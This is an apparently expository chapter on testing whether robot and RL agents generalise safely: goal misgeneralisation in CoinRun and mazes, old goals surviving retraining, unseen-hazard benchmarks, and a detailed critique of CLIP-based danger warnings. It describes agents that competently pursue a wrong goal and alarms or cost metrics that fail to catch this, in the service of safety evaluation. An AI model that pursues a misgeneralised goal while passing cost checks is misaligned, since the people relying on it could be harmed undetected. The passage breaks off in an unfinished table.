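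A low score alone can't distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is lost. Langosco and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent's path $\tau$ looks more like the work of a policy pursuing some goal or of a policy with no goal at all:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over the reward functions the agent might be pursuing, $d$ over policies not optimised for any goal, and $\eta$ is each candidate's prior weight. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

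In a small gridworld, the calculated probability that a policy was pursuing a goal was 99.99% when the policy walked straight to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it got stuck after its starting point moved. In bigger environments, this calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out, so an evaluator usually has to guess what goal the agent is pursuing and test the guess.

### How much variety the goal needs

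Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of coins the agents missed, and more random placement helped further. When the coin is placed randomly, an agent that runs past it earns nothing, so getting the coin and reaching the end of the level no longer bring the same reward.

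A second experiment suggests that small variations around the usual place help less. The agent, a mouse, had to find cheese in a maze. At first the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the researchers gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. As the area grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed completely at random, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large. For the fetching robot, it may be better to put the mug somewhere completely different in a few training rooms than to shift it around the same table in all of them.

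Moving the goal doesn't help if the agent is confused about what the goal looks like. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Either choice was consistent with its training, where the goal had always been both yellow and a line.

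Agents can also learn to pursue things that were only a means to the reward. In a game where keys open chests and only open chests earn points, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

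### Competent and wrong

A robot that is lost in a new room, like Robot B earlier, often does little harm. A robot with the wrong goal can steer round every vase, open the right drawer and hand someone a knife instead of a mug. Langosco and colleagues argue that having the wrong goal is the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. Accidents with a heavy robot can be serious too, but most of them add to the recorded cost, while handing over the knife does so only if someone thought to include it.

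The CoinRun results also don't show whether the agents still avoided obstacles when the goal changed. Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels with the coin in its usual place, and how often they missed the coin on levels where it had moved. The agents probably avoided obstacles about as well as before, since they were still running right, as they had practised. An agent that pursued the moved coin might well die more often, because it would have to leave that path, perhaps by jumping onto a ledge or turning back towards an enemy. So an agent that ignores the new goal can have a lower cost than one that pursues it, and an evaluator who looks only at cost would prefer the wrong agent.

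An alarm may not detect the mistake either. Kenton and colleagues tested a warning score in CoinRun that relied on the agents' estimates of future reward. Langosco and colleagues examined the same kind of estimate in their own agents, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An alarm based on this estimate would probably not go off when the agent ran past the coin.

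The simplest precaution is to record which object the robot went for. The evaluator can also choose objects that distinguish between the possible goals. If all the mugs in training were blue, a robot that had learned to go for blue objects would look safe in a room with a blue mug and a grey knife. The test room should therefore contain a red mug and a blue-handled knife. If the robot takes the knife, it was probably following colour.

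### Old goals that outlast retraining

Most robots learn more than one task, and an earlier goal may affect how they behave after training on a later one. Brown and Young (2026) tested this systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

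Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them again, on the same goal or a different one, to make 96 more. They later added agents trained with a background object in the maze, for a total of 298. Each test maze held two objects drawn from 24 combinations of shape and colour, including one colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Every agent ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

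The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects that they never had to choose between during training.

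Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite when their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both groups trained networks on images with PPO, so the difference may come from the shapes and colours they used. Brown and Young found that crosses had an especially strong influence and black an especially weak one. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a robot will generalise by shape or by colour without testing it.

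Most importantly for safety, agents continued to value features of their first goal after a second round of training in which those features brought no reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the new goal's other feature less.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal reaches a target value $V$. If $u$ lists the feature values, $\phi$ marks the goal's features with ones, and the matrix $K$ describes how quickly training on one feature changes the value of each feature, the values after training are approximately

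$$u'=u+\frac{V-\phi\cdot u}{\phi\cdot K\phi}\,K\phi$$

In an invented example, $V$ is 1, shapes gain value four times as fast as colours, and features do not affect each other. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Value of cross | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value of ring | 0 | 0.64 |
| Red cross in total | 1.00 | 1.16 |
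| Red ring in total | 0.20 | 1.00 |

After the second round, the agent reliably goes to red rings when they are the only objects in the maze. But if a red cross is there too, the agent prefers the cross, because the second round had no crosses and so didn't lower their value. The example also reproduces the other effect, since "ring" would have risen to 0.80 instead of 0.64 if the first goal had been a blue cross.

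The fitted model uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent trained on.

Suppose the robot was trained first to fetch knives and then to fetch mugs, and it goes to a home where knives are hazards. It may still reach for a knife on the counter, even if it fetched mugs flawlessly throughout its second round of training. This is an extrapolation, since Brown and Young's mazes contained no hazards, they trained each agent only once, and they used one type of network. A simple precaution would be to leave some knives in the rooms during the second round and penalise the robot for touching them. An evaluator should also ask which objects a robot was previously trained to fetch, and include them in the test.

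### New things to fetch

If the target is new, the robot first has to understand the request. In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of unseen request in a simulated world without hazards. The agent could move, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them food or water. Its network processed each object separately with the same weights and then combined the results.

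| Unseen request | What training included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp red tree | Grasping other red things and trees of other colours | Good |
| Grasp any animal | Growing animals, grasping other things | Good |
| Grasp any fly | Growing flies, grasping other things | Good |
| Grow any plant | Growing animals, grasping plants | Weaker |
| Grasp any flower | No request containing the word "flower" | Failed |

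The pattern resembles the orange-duck result. The agent could recombine words and objects it knew, but it failed when a word was unknown. Plants were harder because they grow only with water, whereas animals also accept food, so the agent couldn't simply repeat what had worked for animals.

Karch and colleagues also added objects to the scene. The agent had trained with three at a time. It still did reasonably well on familiar requests with up to ten, but its success on unseen requests fell quickly as the number grew. An evaluator who adds hazards to a room also makes it more crowded, so if the robot then fails to find a whisk, the crowding may have caused the failure rather than the hazards. Replacing background objects with hazards, so that the total stays the same, avoids this problem.

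*HAZARD Challenge* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an agent rescues valuable objects from a simulated fire, flood or storm. By default, the disaster damages the objects but not the agent, so the benchmark measures how well the agent works around danger more than whether it causes harm. The main score is the value of the rescued objects as a share of the total, and a damaged object loses half its value.

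One extra test set contains target objects that were absent from training. New objects add no difficulty when the simulator labels every object for the agent, so Zhou and colleagues ran this test with agents that had to recognise objects from images. They replaced the original recognition program, which had been trained on the familiar objects, with Grounded-SAM, a more powerful system that can find objects from a written description. The table gives the percentage of value rescued.

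| Agent | Fire, familiar targets | Fire, new targets | Flood, familiar targets | Flood, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (nearest object first) | 35.5 | 31.3 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Random | 41.3 | 42.3 | 26.7 | 32.5 |
| Rule-based | 34.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Tree search | 59.2 | 69.6 | 30.6 | 32.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the new recognition program, Grounded-SAM, helps the agents keep most of their effectiveness. That's fair, but the targets and the program changed together, so the table can't show how much harder the new targets are. The tree-search agent rescued ten points more in the fire with unfamiliar objects than in the one with familiar objects. Better recognition could explain the gain, since the same agent reached 75.9% with perfect labels, but unfamiliarity is unlikely to have helped. Running Grounded-SAM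 on the familiar targets as well would separate the two effects.

A second reason for caution is that only one of the five agents had learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, and it did only slightly better than the random agent on familiar targets. Its score in the fire barely changed with new targets, but it had little skill to lose.

### New places to reach

Moving the mug can put the vases on the other side of the robot's route, where a habit of keeping to one side no longer protects them. A new location can therefore make the robot less safe, even though it seems like the easiest kind of new goal because the robot already knows what to look for.

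*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) tests generalization on families of tasks in which the unsafe regions stay fixed while the start, the goal or both shift by the same distance from one task to the next. In the car version, an algorithm trains on the first 5 tasks and is tested on the next 15 without further training. The later positions lie progressively further outside the training range, so the algorithm has to extrapolate. Two simulated robot arms are trained on 4 tasks and tested on 6 new ones.

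As well as counting solved tasks, they score each step with a certificate, a function $C(s,i)$ that assigns a number to every state $s$ in task $i$. They train a neural network to produce it from example paths, using these conditions:

- $C$ is zero or more at safe states along successful paths.
- $C$ falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at every step until the goal.
- $C$ is lower at the start of each task than at the end of the one before.
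- $C$ is negative at every unsafe state.

If the conditions hold exactly, the example paths must be safe and successful. A path whose value starts at 8 and falls by at least 1 per step must reach the goal within 8 steps, because the value can't go below zero. For the same reason, the path can't enter an unsafe state, where the value would be negative.

To evaluate a new agent, the researchers run it on the unseen tasks and count the steps that violate a condition. If the certificate's values along the agent's path are 8, 6, 7 and 4, the step from 6 to 7 is a violation because the agent moved away from its goal by that measure. This can identify the step where things started to go wrong, which a success rate can't.

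Agents with fewer violations solved more unseen tasks in all the experiments, partly because of how violations are counted. After an agent hits an obstacle, every later step counts as a violation, so an agent that crashes early automatically gets a bad score. The proof covers only the example paths. The certificate is a neural network that works outside its training range on unseen tasks, and it may penalise a safe detour that none of the examples took.

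The clearest result, which doesn't depend on the certificate, is that obstacles made the shifted tasks harder to solve. Without obstacles, algorithms designed to generalise, such as GenRL and VariBAD, did well on these tasks. With obstacles, most algorithms solved few of them, and even some of the specialised ones had runs with more than 90% violations. Subramanian and colleagues found the same difficulty in a simplified car task where the agent observes only two numbers.

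The published plots cover only the unseen tasks, so they don't show whether the algorithms learned to avoid the obstacle in the first five tasks and then lost that ability, or never learned it. The obstacle never moved, so the algorithms could have avoided it by memorising one forbidden region, but most of them didn't.

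## Hazards the agent has never met

Suppose the fetching robot was trained around knives and glass vases and now works in a kitchen where a bottle of drain cleaner stands beside the mug. This is the hardest kind of extrapolation because the robot's training included no chemicals. There is a short argument that no robot can pass such a test zero-shot, except by luck.

### The argument for impossibility

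The argument has three premises:

- The task doesn't reveal the danger. A request for the mug says nothing about drain cleaner, and the robot earns the same reward whether or not the bottle tips over.
- Training contained no drain cleaner, so the robot never incurred cost for touching any.
- A policy has a reason to avoid an object only if the task or an example in training supplied one.

If all three hold, the robot has no reason to treat the drain cleaner differently from a bottle of water.

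Two imaginary kitchens make this exact. They look identical, but touching the bottle incurs cost in kitchen A and is harmless in kitchen B. The robot has had the same training and gets the same camera images in both, so it avoids the bottle with the same probability $a$. In A it touches the bottle with probability $1-a$, and in B it makes a needless detour with probability $a$. The two error rates always have the same sum:

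$$(1-a)+a=1$$

Tossing a coin gives the same total, and no training method can lower it.

That much is correct, but real kitchens are not split evenly between A and B. Drain cleaner burns skin in all of them, so a robot whose earlier learning or built-in assumptions favour A will do better than chance. The robot therefore needs knowledge from outside its examples of drain cleaner, and whether it can have any depends on the argument's premises.

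The first premise is false for many ordinary obstacles, because bumping into them also gets in the way of the task. *SafeDojo* (2026) presents a method for training robot arms to avoid collisions. On one task, the arm succeeded 60% of the time when trained with a safety constraint and 40% when trained without one. The paper attributes the difference to collisions, which block the arm, loosen its grip and push the target away. An arm trained only to succeed can therefore learn some avoidance. But it can nudge a bottle of drain cleaner aside without losing the mug, so the premise holds for that hazard unless someone mentions the danger.

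A network trained from scratch on a clean split has never met the test hazards, but a robot model pretrained on web images and text usually has. Its pretraining data probably included drain cleaner, for example.

The third premise is the weakest. A robot that has learned to avoid knives may also avoid scissors the first time it encounters them, because both have blades. It can learn to avoid one category from examples of another if the two share a feature it can detect.

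The robot can also avoid the bottle without knowing anything about it, by keeping away from unfamiliar objects. If touching an unknown object does harm $h$ with probability $p$, and going round it carries a penalty $k$, the detour is worthwhile when $ph>k$. With a harm of 50 and a penalty of 1, the detour is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%. This habit is sensible unless the task requires handling an unfamiliar object, such as fetching a whisk when the robot has never seen one.

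### What can supply the missing knowledge

The remaining sources of knowledge about the hazard itself are shared visible features, a written constraint and pretraining. Objects that look more or less dangerous than they are help to tell these sources apart. Examples are a rubber toy knife and a water bottle that someone has filled with drain cleaner.

| What the robot relies on | Drain cleaner in its own bottle | Toy knife | Drain cleaner in a water bottle |
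|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared with knives and vases | Probably no help | Avoids it needlessly | No help |
| A written rule against chemicals and blades | Helps if the robot can tell that this is a chemical | Depends on whether it can tell rubber from steel | No help unless the rule names this bottle |
| Pretraining on images and text | Probably helps | May recognise a toy | No help |
| Caution about anything unfamiliar | Avoids it | Avoids it if it looks unlike the training knives | No help, since water bottles are familiar |

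A robot given a written rule about an unfamiliar hazard must still recognise what the rule covers. "Keep away from corrosive chemicals" works only if the robot already knows that drain cleaner is corrosive, whereas "keep away from the blue bottle by the sink" requires it to recognise only colour and place. Yang and colleagues' HazardWorld doesn't test either case, since its written rules cover only familiar dangers.

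Avoiding the toy knife should count as correct if it looks exactly like a real one, as with the plastic copy of a glass vase. If the toy is bright orange with a rounded tip, refusing to move it should count as a mistake. An evaluator can decide between the two by showing people the robot's own images and asking which knife is real.

A robot cannot recognize the hazard in the water bottle from its appearance. Without a warning, every robot willing to handle water bottles will fail, however capable it is. If someone tells the robot what the bottle contains, the case becomes a useful test of whether the robot uses that information.

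Most of the robot benchmarks described as testing unseen hazards involve easier cases than these.

### Unseen obstacles in LIBERO-Safety

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark of five task groups for robot arms. Each group has three levels, numbered 0 to 2, with five tasks per level. Four groups test physical safety, and the fifth tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions.

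The training set has 19,664 demonstrations from Levels 0 and 1 of the four physical groups, and none from Level 2. A planning program with exact knowledge of every object's position generated the movements, and people then screened out any unsafe ones. The models learned by imitating these demonstrations, so they had examples of avoiding obstacles but were never penalized for hitting one.

Level 2 means something different in each group of tasks. The grasping tasks place familiar objects in unfamiliar orientations, while the tasks where the arm works with a person change only the wording of the instruction. New hazards appear in only two groups. One has unfamiliar obstacles on the table, and the other has a person's hand in new postures, holding unfamiliar objects.

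A collision or any other violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so the success rate includes only episodes completed without a violation. The table compares Level 2 with Level 0. Obstacles stand still in both of these levels but move in Level 1.

| Model | Table, familiar obstacles | Table, new obstacles | Hand, familiar object | Hand, new object and posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 58.0% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
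| GR00T N1.6 | 55.3% | 52.7% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 52.7% | 49.3% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.3% | 40.0% | 61.3% | 42.7% |

Cui and colleagues report a near-total collapse at Level 2 for several models. This description fits the grasping tasks, where OpenVLA-OFT fell from 50.0% to 1.3%, but new obstacles had a much smaller effect on most models. OpenVLA-OFT was again the exception, losing 25 and 19 points, although it had the best score of the four when obstacles were familiar.

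Success rates count collisions and other failures together. With a new object in the person's hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%, so roughly four out of five failures involved no collision. Cui and colleagues describe arms that stopped, swung back and forth until time ran out, or picked up a similar-looking object. The planning program, which had perfect information, succeeded 87.0% of the time without colliding.

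In a separate experiment that changed one thing at a time in the Level 0 table tasks, new layouts raised the collision rate of π0.5 more than unseen objects did. The rate was 2.7% with nothing changed, 3.3% with unseen objects and 6.3% with new layouts. These percentages fit about 300 episodes per condition, which would mean 8, 10 and 19 collisions. The two extra collisions with unseen objects could easily be chance, but the eleven extra with new layouts are less likely to be.

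This doesn't refute the impossibility argument, because every obstacle in these tasks poses the same danger, a collision with the arm. A model that has learned to steer round solid objects can treat a new one the same way without knowing what it is. Cui and colleagues describe the new table obstacles as having unfamiliar shapes, which could mean new categories or only new instances of old ones, but the correct action is the same either way.

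In an exploratory check with all the obstacles removed, π0.5 took a direct path to the target instead of repeating the curved detours from its training. This suggests that the detours were a response to the obstacles and not a memorised habit.

The group on dangerous instructions is closer to the drain cleaner example, because recognising the danger takes knowledge about the world. A model gets a picture and a request and predicts whether carrying out the request would be safe. The training set contained none of these examples, so any relevant knowledge came from pretraining.

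| Model | Openly malicious requests refused | Physical hazards refused | Subtle traps refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

Pretraining evidently gave the models some knowledge of danger, but it was patchy. Each figure comes from 50 trials. The rate covers only dangerous requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Ruling that out would require testing harmless requests from similar scenes. Both models are specialised robot models, and the best general-purpose models of 2026 may well do better.

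### New positions in SafeLIBERO

SafeLIBERO is another set of sixteen simulated tasks for a robot arm, divided into four groups. An obstacle stands near the target object at Level I, and farther away but in the arm's path at Level II. *SafeDojo* trains on Level I and reports Level II as a zero-shot test of unseen obstacle configurations. The stated difference between the levels is the obstacle's position, so Level II tests new layouts, not new categories or instances.

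SafeDojo trains the robot inside a video predictor so that it can make its mistakes without breaking anything. From one starting image, the robot model proposes 16 sequences of movements, and the predictor generates the video that should follow from each. One network estimates how well the task is going in the predicted frames. Another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at every step, and the average of the 16 highest probabilities becomes the sequence's cost. SafeDojo then compares each sequence with the others in its group:

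$$\hat A_i=\hat A_i^{\,r}-\eta\,\hat A_i^{\,c}$$

Here $\hat A_i^{\,r}$ measures how far the reward of sequence $i$ is above the group's average, $\hat A_i^{\,c}$ is the same measure for cost, and $\eta$ is a weight that rises whenever the average cost exceeds a budget of 0.2. Training makes sequences with a high $\hat A_i$ more likely.

The table gives safe success rates. Every method starts from the same pretrained robot model. SafeVLA is an earlier method that also trains under a cost budget, but without a video predictor.

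| Method | Level I (trained) | Level II (new positions) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (OpenVLA-OFT) | 39.0% | 43.4% | +4.4 |
| AEGIS, a filter that corrects unsafe movements | 28.5% | 30.5% | +2.0 |
| PPO with reward only | 39.9% | 43.3% | +3.4 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 49.5% | +4.5 |
| WMPO, a video predictor without a safety cost | 44.9% | 46.1% | +1.2 |
| WoVR, likewise | 37.6% | 44.0% | +6.4 |
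| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% | −3.6 |

SafeDojo ranks first at both levels, but its lead over SafeVLA shrinks from 8.25 points to about 0.12. The percentages are consistent with 800 episodes per method, in which case the remaining lead would be a single episode.

The other six methods all did better at Level II, so it is probably the easier level. Comparing each method with plain imitation accounts for this difference in difficulty. SafeVLA's advantage over imitation was 6.0 points at Level I and 6.1 at Level II, so it carried over fully to the new positions. SafeDojo's advantage fell from 14.3 points to 6.2. More than half of its advantage applied only to obstacles near the target, perhaps because its contact predictor had mostly learned what those collisions look like.

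| Test | What is new | Does the robot have to recognise a new kind of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Safety, table obstacles, Level 2 | Object, either a new instance or a new category | No, all obstacles are things to steer round |
| LIBERO-Safety, objects in a hand, Level 2 | Object and hand posture | No, for the same reason |
| LIBERO-Safety, dangerous instructions | The whole task, relative to the benchmark's training set | Yes, using knowledge from pretraining |
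| SafeLIBERO, Level II | Position | No |

### Warnings from a captioning model

A robot would most likely learn about drain cleaner from pretraining, so it matters whether a pretrained model can give it a usable danger signal. *Seeing Before Colliding*, from June 2026, claimed that one can, at least for racing and traffic. Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming, who wrote it, withdrew most of that claim in two papers published that September and October. No outside group has been involved so far.

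The pretrained model is CLIP, a network from 2021 that measures how well an image matches a caption. Tetteh and Fleming used it without further training to compare images of the simulated car with four captions describing safe driving, such as "the racecar is making steady forward progress", and four describing danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

The appeal of this is timing. The simulator records a cost only once the car has hit something, which at racing speed is too late. Constrained PPO controls cost with a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward and rises when the average cost $J_C$ exceeds the budget $d$. Tetteh and Fleming added a second term:

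$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_1(J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c-\tau)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average danger score over a batch of driving, $\tau$ is a reference level, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set how strongly each term counts. The agent also earned a small bonus for images that matched the safe captions. In the full version, a confidence weight $\kappa$ multiplied the bonus:

$$\kappa=\big|2\sigma\big(s(m-m_0)\big)-1\big|$$

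The margin $m$ is the safe score minus the danger score, $\sigma$ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1, and $s$ and $m_0$ are settings. The weight is near 0 when the margin is close to $m_0$ and near 1 when the margin is far from $m_0$.

The June paper illustrates the early warning with one episode in which the danger score rises several steps before the recorded cost. Its broader evidence comes from tests on what it calls held-out episodes. A catastrophe is an episode whose cost exceeds four times the budget.

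| Environment | Catastrophes, constrained PPO | Catastrophes, with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, hardest track | 2% | 8% |
| Car among hazard zones | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Traffic, easy | 30% | 35% |
| Traffic, medium | 41% | 26% |
| Traffic, hard | 33% | 31% |

Only the 15-point improvement in medium traffic was statistically clear, with a 95% interval from 5 to 26 points.

### Few crashes and almost no driving

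Constrained PPO, the earlier example of Robot B's behaviour, had a catastrophe rate of 2% on the racing track, but its agents barely moved. *Seeing Before Colliding* reports that their return was near zero on the test maps, compared with about 40 in training.

The comparison is invalid. The June paper's own training results give constrained PPO a return of only 0.7 on this track, so the 40 seems to belong to the agents with captions. Those agents didn't get that return by driving, either. Their logged return included the caption bonus, which was 0.1 times a match score of about 0.64 at every step, or about 64 points over 1,000 steps. Agents without the confidence weight logged almost exactly 64 on all three versions of the track, with or without obstacles.

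Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, removed the bonus. The agents with captions and the confidence weight averaged a return of 31.8 late in training but 0.06 in tests scored on driving alone. In 1,000 test episodes, no agent of any type completed any of the track's seven stages, so the baseline had no driving skill to lose on new maps.

Across six groups of agents, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven, with a correlation of 0.98, so a low cost on this track mostly means the car didn't go far. The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. The caption agents had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for one version of constrained PPO and 18.3% for another.

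### A leak that survived its repair

The traffic results had a different problem. MetaDrive, the traffic simulator, turns a seed into a scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios in the pool and keeping the remainder:

$$\text{scenario}=\text{seed}\bmod N$$

Tetteh and Fleming tested on seeds from 10,000 upwards. With the default pool of $N=100$, seed 10,000 gives scenario 0, seed 10,001 gives scenario 1, and so on, and every test scenario was also a training scenario. In the June paper, they report catastrophe rates of about 40% for both methods with this pool. They enlarged the pool to 10,000 and concluded that the test scenarios were now unseen.

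But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test seeds still led to scenarios 0, 1, 2 and so on, which were in the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledged this in September and confirmed it in October by running one policy on seeds 7 and 10,007, which produced identical episodes.

The larger pool probably did reduce the overlap. Each agent trained for a million steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so it completed at least 1,000 episodes. If each one drew its scenario at random, the chance that a particular test scenario came up in training was at least

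$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{1{,}000}\approx 10\%$$

With a pool of 100, overlap would have been practically certain. The researchers didn't record which scenarios the agents trained on, so nobody can measure the true overlap. The June paper reports the improvement in medium traffic from 41% to 26% as a result of the repaired pool, but the September paper reports the same figures for the pool of 100. Training on scenarios 0 to 9,999 and testing with a pool of, say, 20,000 would have actually fixed the problem, because seed 10,000 would then stay 10,000.

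Tetteh and Fleming trained new agents for the September paper and tested them on more episodes, with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator each time, and the pattern changed completely.

| Traffic | Constrained PPO | With captions | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |

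The improvement in medium traffic disappeared, a new one appeared in hard traffic, and the method now seemed harmful in easy traffic. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of this. When the researchers trained two sets of agents in the same way for hard traffic, the catastrophe rates on their shared seeds differed by 11.5 points, nearly as much as the 12.2-point improvement. The caption-trained agents may also have improved in hard traffic partly because they drove less. There, 28.6% of their episodes had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% for constrained PPO.

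### What the caption score responds to

Whatever caused the improvement in hard traffic, it wasn't an early warning through the multiplier. Averaging the danger score over a whole batch of driving discards the order of events, so even a perfect alarm would lose its timing. The added term was also tiny. When $\lambda$ settles, the two terms in its update cancel, and in the September version of the update this happens at

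$$J_C=d+\eta_2(\tau-\bar c)=25+0.01\,(0.5-0.624)\approx 24.999$$

The captions in effect tightened a budget of 25 by about 0.001. Tetteh and Fleming also recalculated the multiplier's history for 189 training runs, leaving out the caption term, and the multiplier never changed by more than 0.0004.

They then checked whether CLIP's scores rose before a crash on the racing track. For each moment without contact, they noted whether the car hit something within the next 1 to 40 steps. The AUC is the probability that a random moment shortly before contact has a higher score than a random one with no contact coming soon, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect warning. They calculated 96 AUCs for different scores, time windows and agents, all between 0.149 and 0.497, so the danger score didn't rise before crashes.

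An AUC of 0.149 can still be informative, because a score that reliably falls before a crash could work as an alarm if inverted. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) investigated this drop by applying CLIP to recordings of three agents that had never received its scores, so the scores could not have influenced the driving. The recordings contained 130 separate collisions. The confidence weight, which mostly follows the margin between the safe and danger scores, dropped about 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, before contact. The drop remained when they compared these moments with others in which obstacles were at the same distance and in the same direction.

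The score contains some information about coming collisions. If that information came from detecting an obstacle, the score should drop most when one is close. It dropped by 0.34 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was close, which is within the range of chance, and by 1.37 when the nearest obstacle was far away. The researchers didn't formally test the difference, but it is the opposite of what a hazard detector should show.

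Rewriting the safe captions gave a clearer answer, because the recordings stayed exactly the same.

| Safe captions | Change in their score before contact, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.53 |
| Negated | −0.51 |
| Implausible claims about the same racecar | −0.36 (could be chance) |
| Unrelated scenes | +0.44 |

Captions denying that the car was driving safely gave almost the same result, but changing the subject of the captions reversed it. All eight original captions describe a car, mostly on a racetrack, and a score based only on what they have in common retained 73% of the drop. This is probably because a car about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so the view looks less like a normal racing scene and matches both the safe and danger captions less well.

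The result also depends on the camera's viewpoint. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments from four viewpoints, and on the racing track only the driver's view gave a clear drop. In another environment, only the two overhead views did. A robot maker who moved the camera could therefore lose the signal without noticing.

These findings apply mainly to one small version of CLIP. In a larger version, the danger score did rise by 0.84 standard deviations before contact, apparently because that version separates the safe captions from the danger captions more clearly. Tetteh and Fleming haven't tested whether that rise comes from visible obstacles. Newer and larger models may give a real warning, and the same controls would show whether they do.

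In the last control, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether better driving proves that the score works. They trained one group of agents for hard traffic with the confidence weight fixed at its average value, 0.85, so it carried no information about the current image. They trained another group with weights copied from a different episode.

| Confidence weight | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| No captions at all | 28.1% |
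| Calculated from the current image | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 17.6% |
| Copied from another episode | 21.0% |

The fixed confidence weight did at least as well as the real one, and the difference could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the safety gain can arise without visual information that changes from frame to frame. This may go slightly too far, because in the September version of the method the bonus also contains the current image's match with the safe captions, which fixing the weight would leave in place. But on the racing track the match score barely varied, so the agent received nearly the same bonus at every step. If the same is true in traffic, the agents may simply have learned to drive in a way that prolongs the episode. An experiment with a truly constant bonus would settle whether the safety gain requires changing visual information.

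None of these experiments included a new hazard, since barriers and other cars were present throughout training. But the same controls would work for a new hazard such as drain cleaner. An evaluator could record a robot that never receives the caption score in two matched kitchens, one with drain cleaner and one with a water bottle. Both recordings would then be scored against a caption about a dangerous chemical and a caption that only describes a kitchen. If the chemical caption scores the same in both kitchens, the pretrained model has not supplied the missing knowledge, however safely the robot behaves.

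## Learning during the test and what it costs

In a zero-shot test, a robot that spills drain cleaner does not learn from the spill. An evaluator can instead have the environment send a cost signal when the bottle tips over, and let the robot learn from it during the test. If the robot then behaves differently, it has adapted.

The impossibility argument is much weaker when the robot gets cost signals during the test. It can then tell the dangerous kitchen from the harmless one by touching the bottle, but if the kitchen is dangerous, it has already done the harm by the time it finds out. If a home contains ten unrelated new hazards and nothing else warns the robot, it may have to cause ten accidents to learn about them all.

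HazardWorld falls between the two kinds of test because its agents keep training on new rewards but without cost signals.

### What a test with adaptation has to report

Suppose a robot spends several episodes in the same unfamiliar room. Let $C_k$ be its cost in episode $k$, averaged over many such rooms. An evaluator should report every $C_k$, the return and cost once behaviour has settled, and the total cost up to that point:

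$$H=\sum_{k=1}^{m} C_k$$

Here $m$ is the last episode before the robot settles. Before the test, the evaluator has to choose a rule for deciding when the robot has settled, such as "cost stays within 0.5 of its final level from here on". The table gives invented costs for two robots.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
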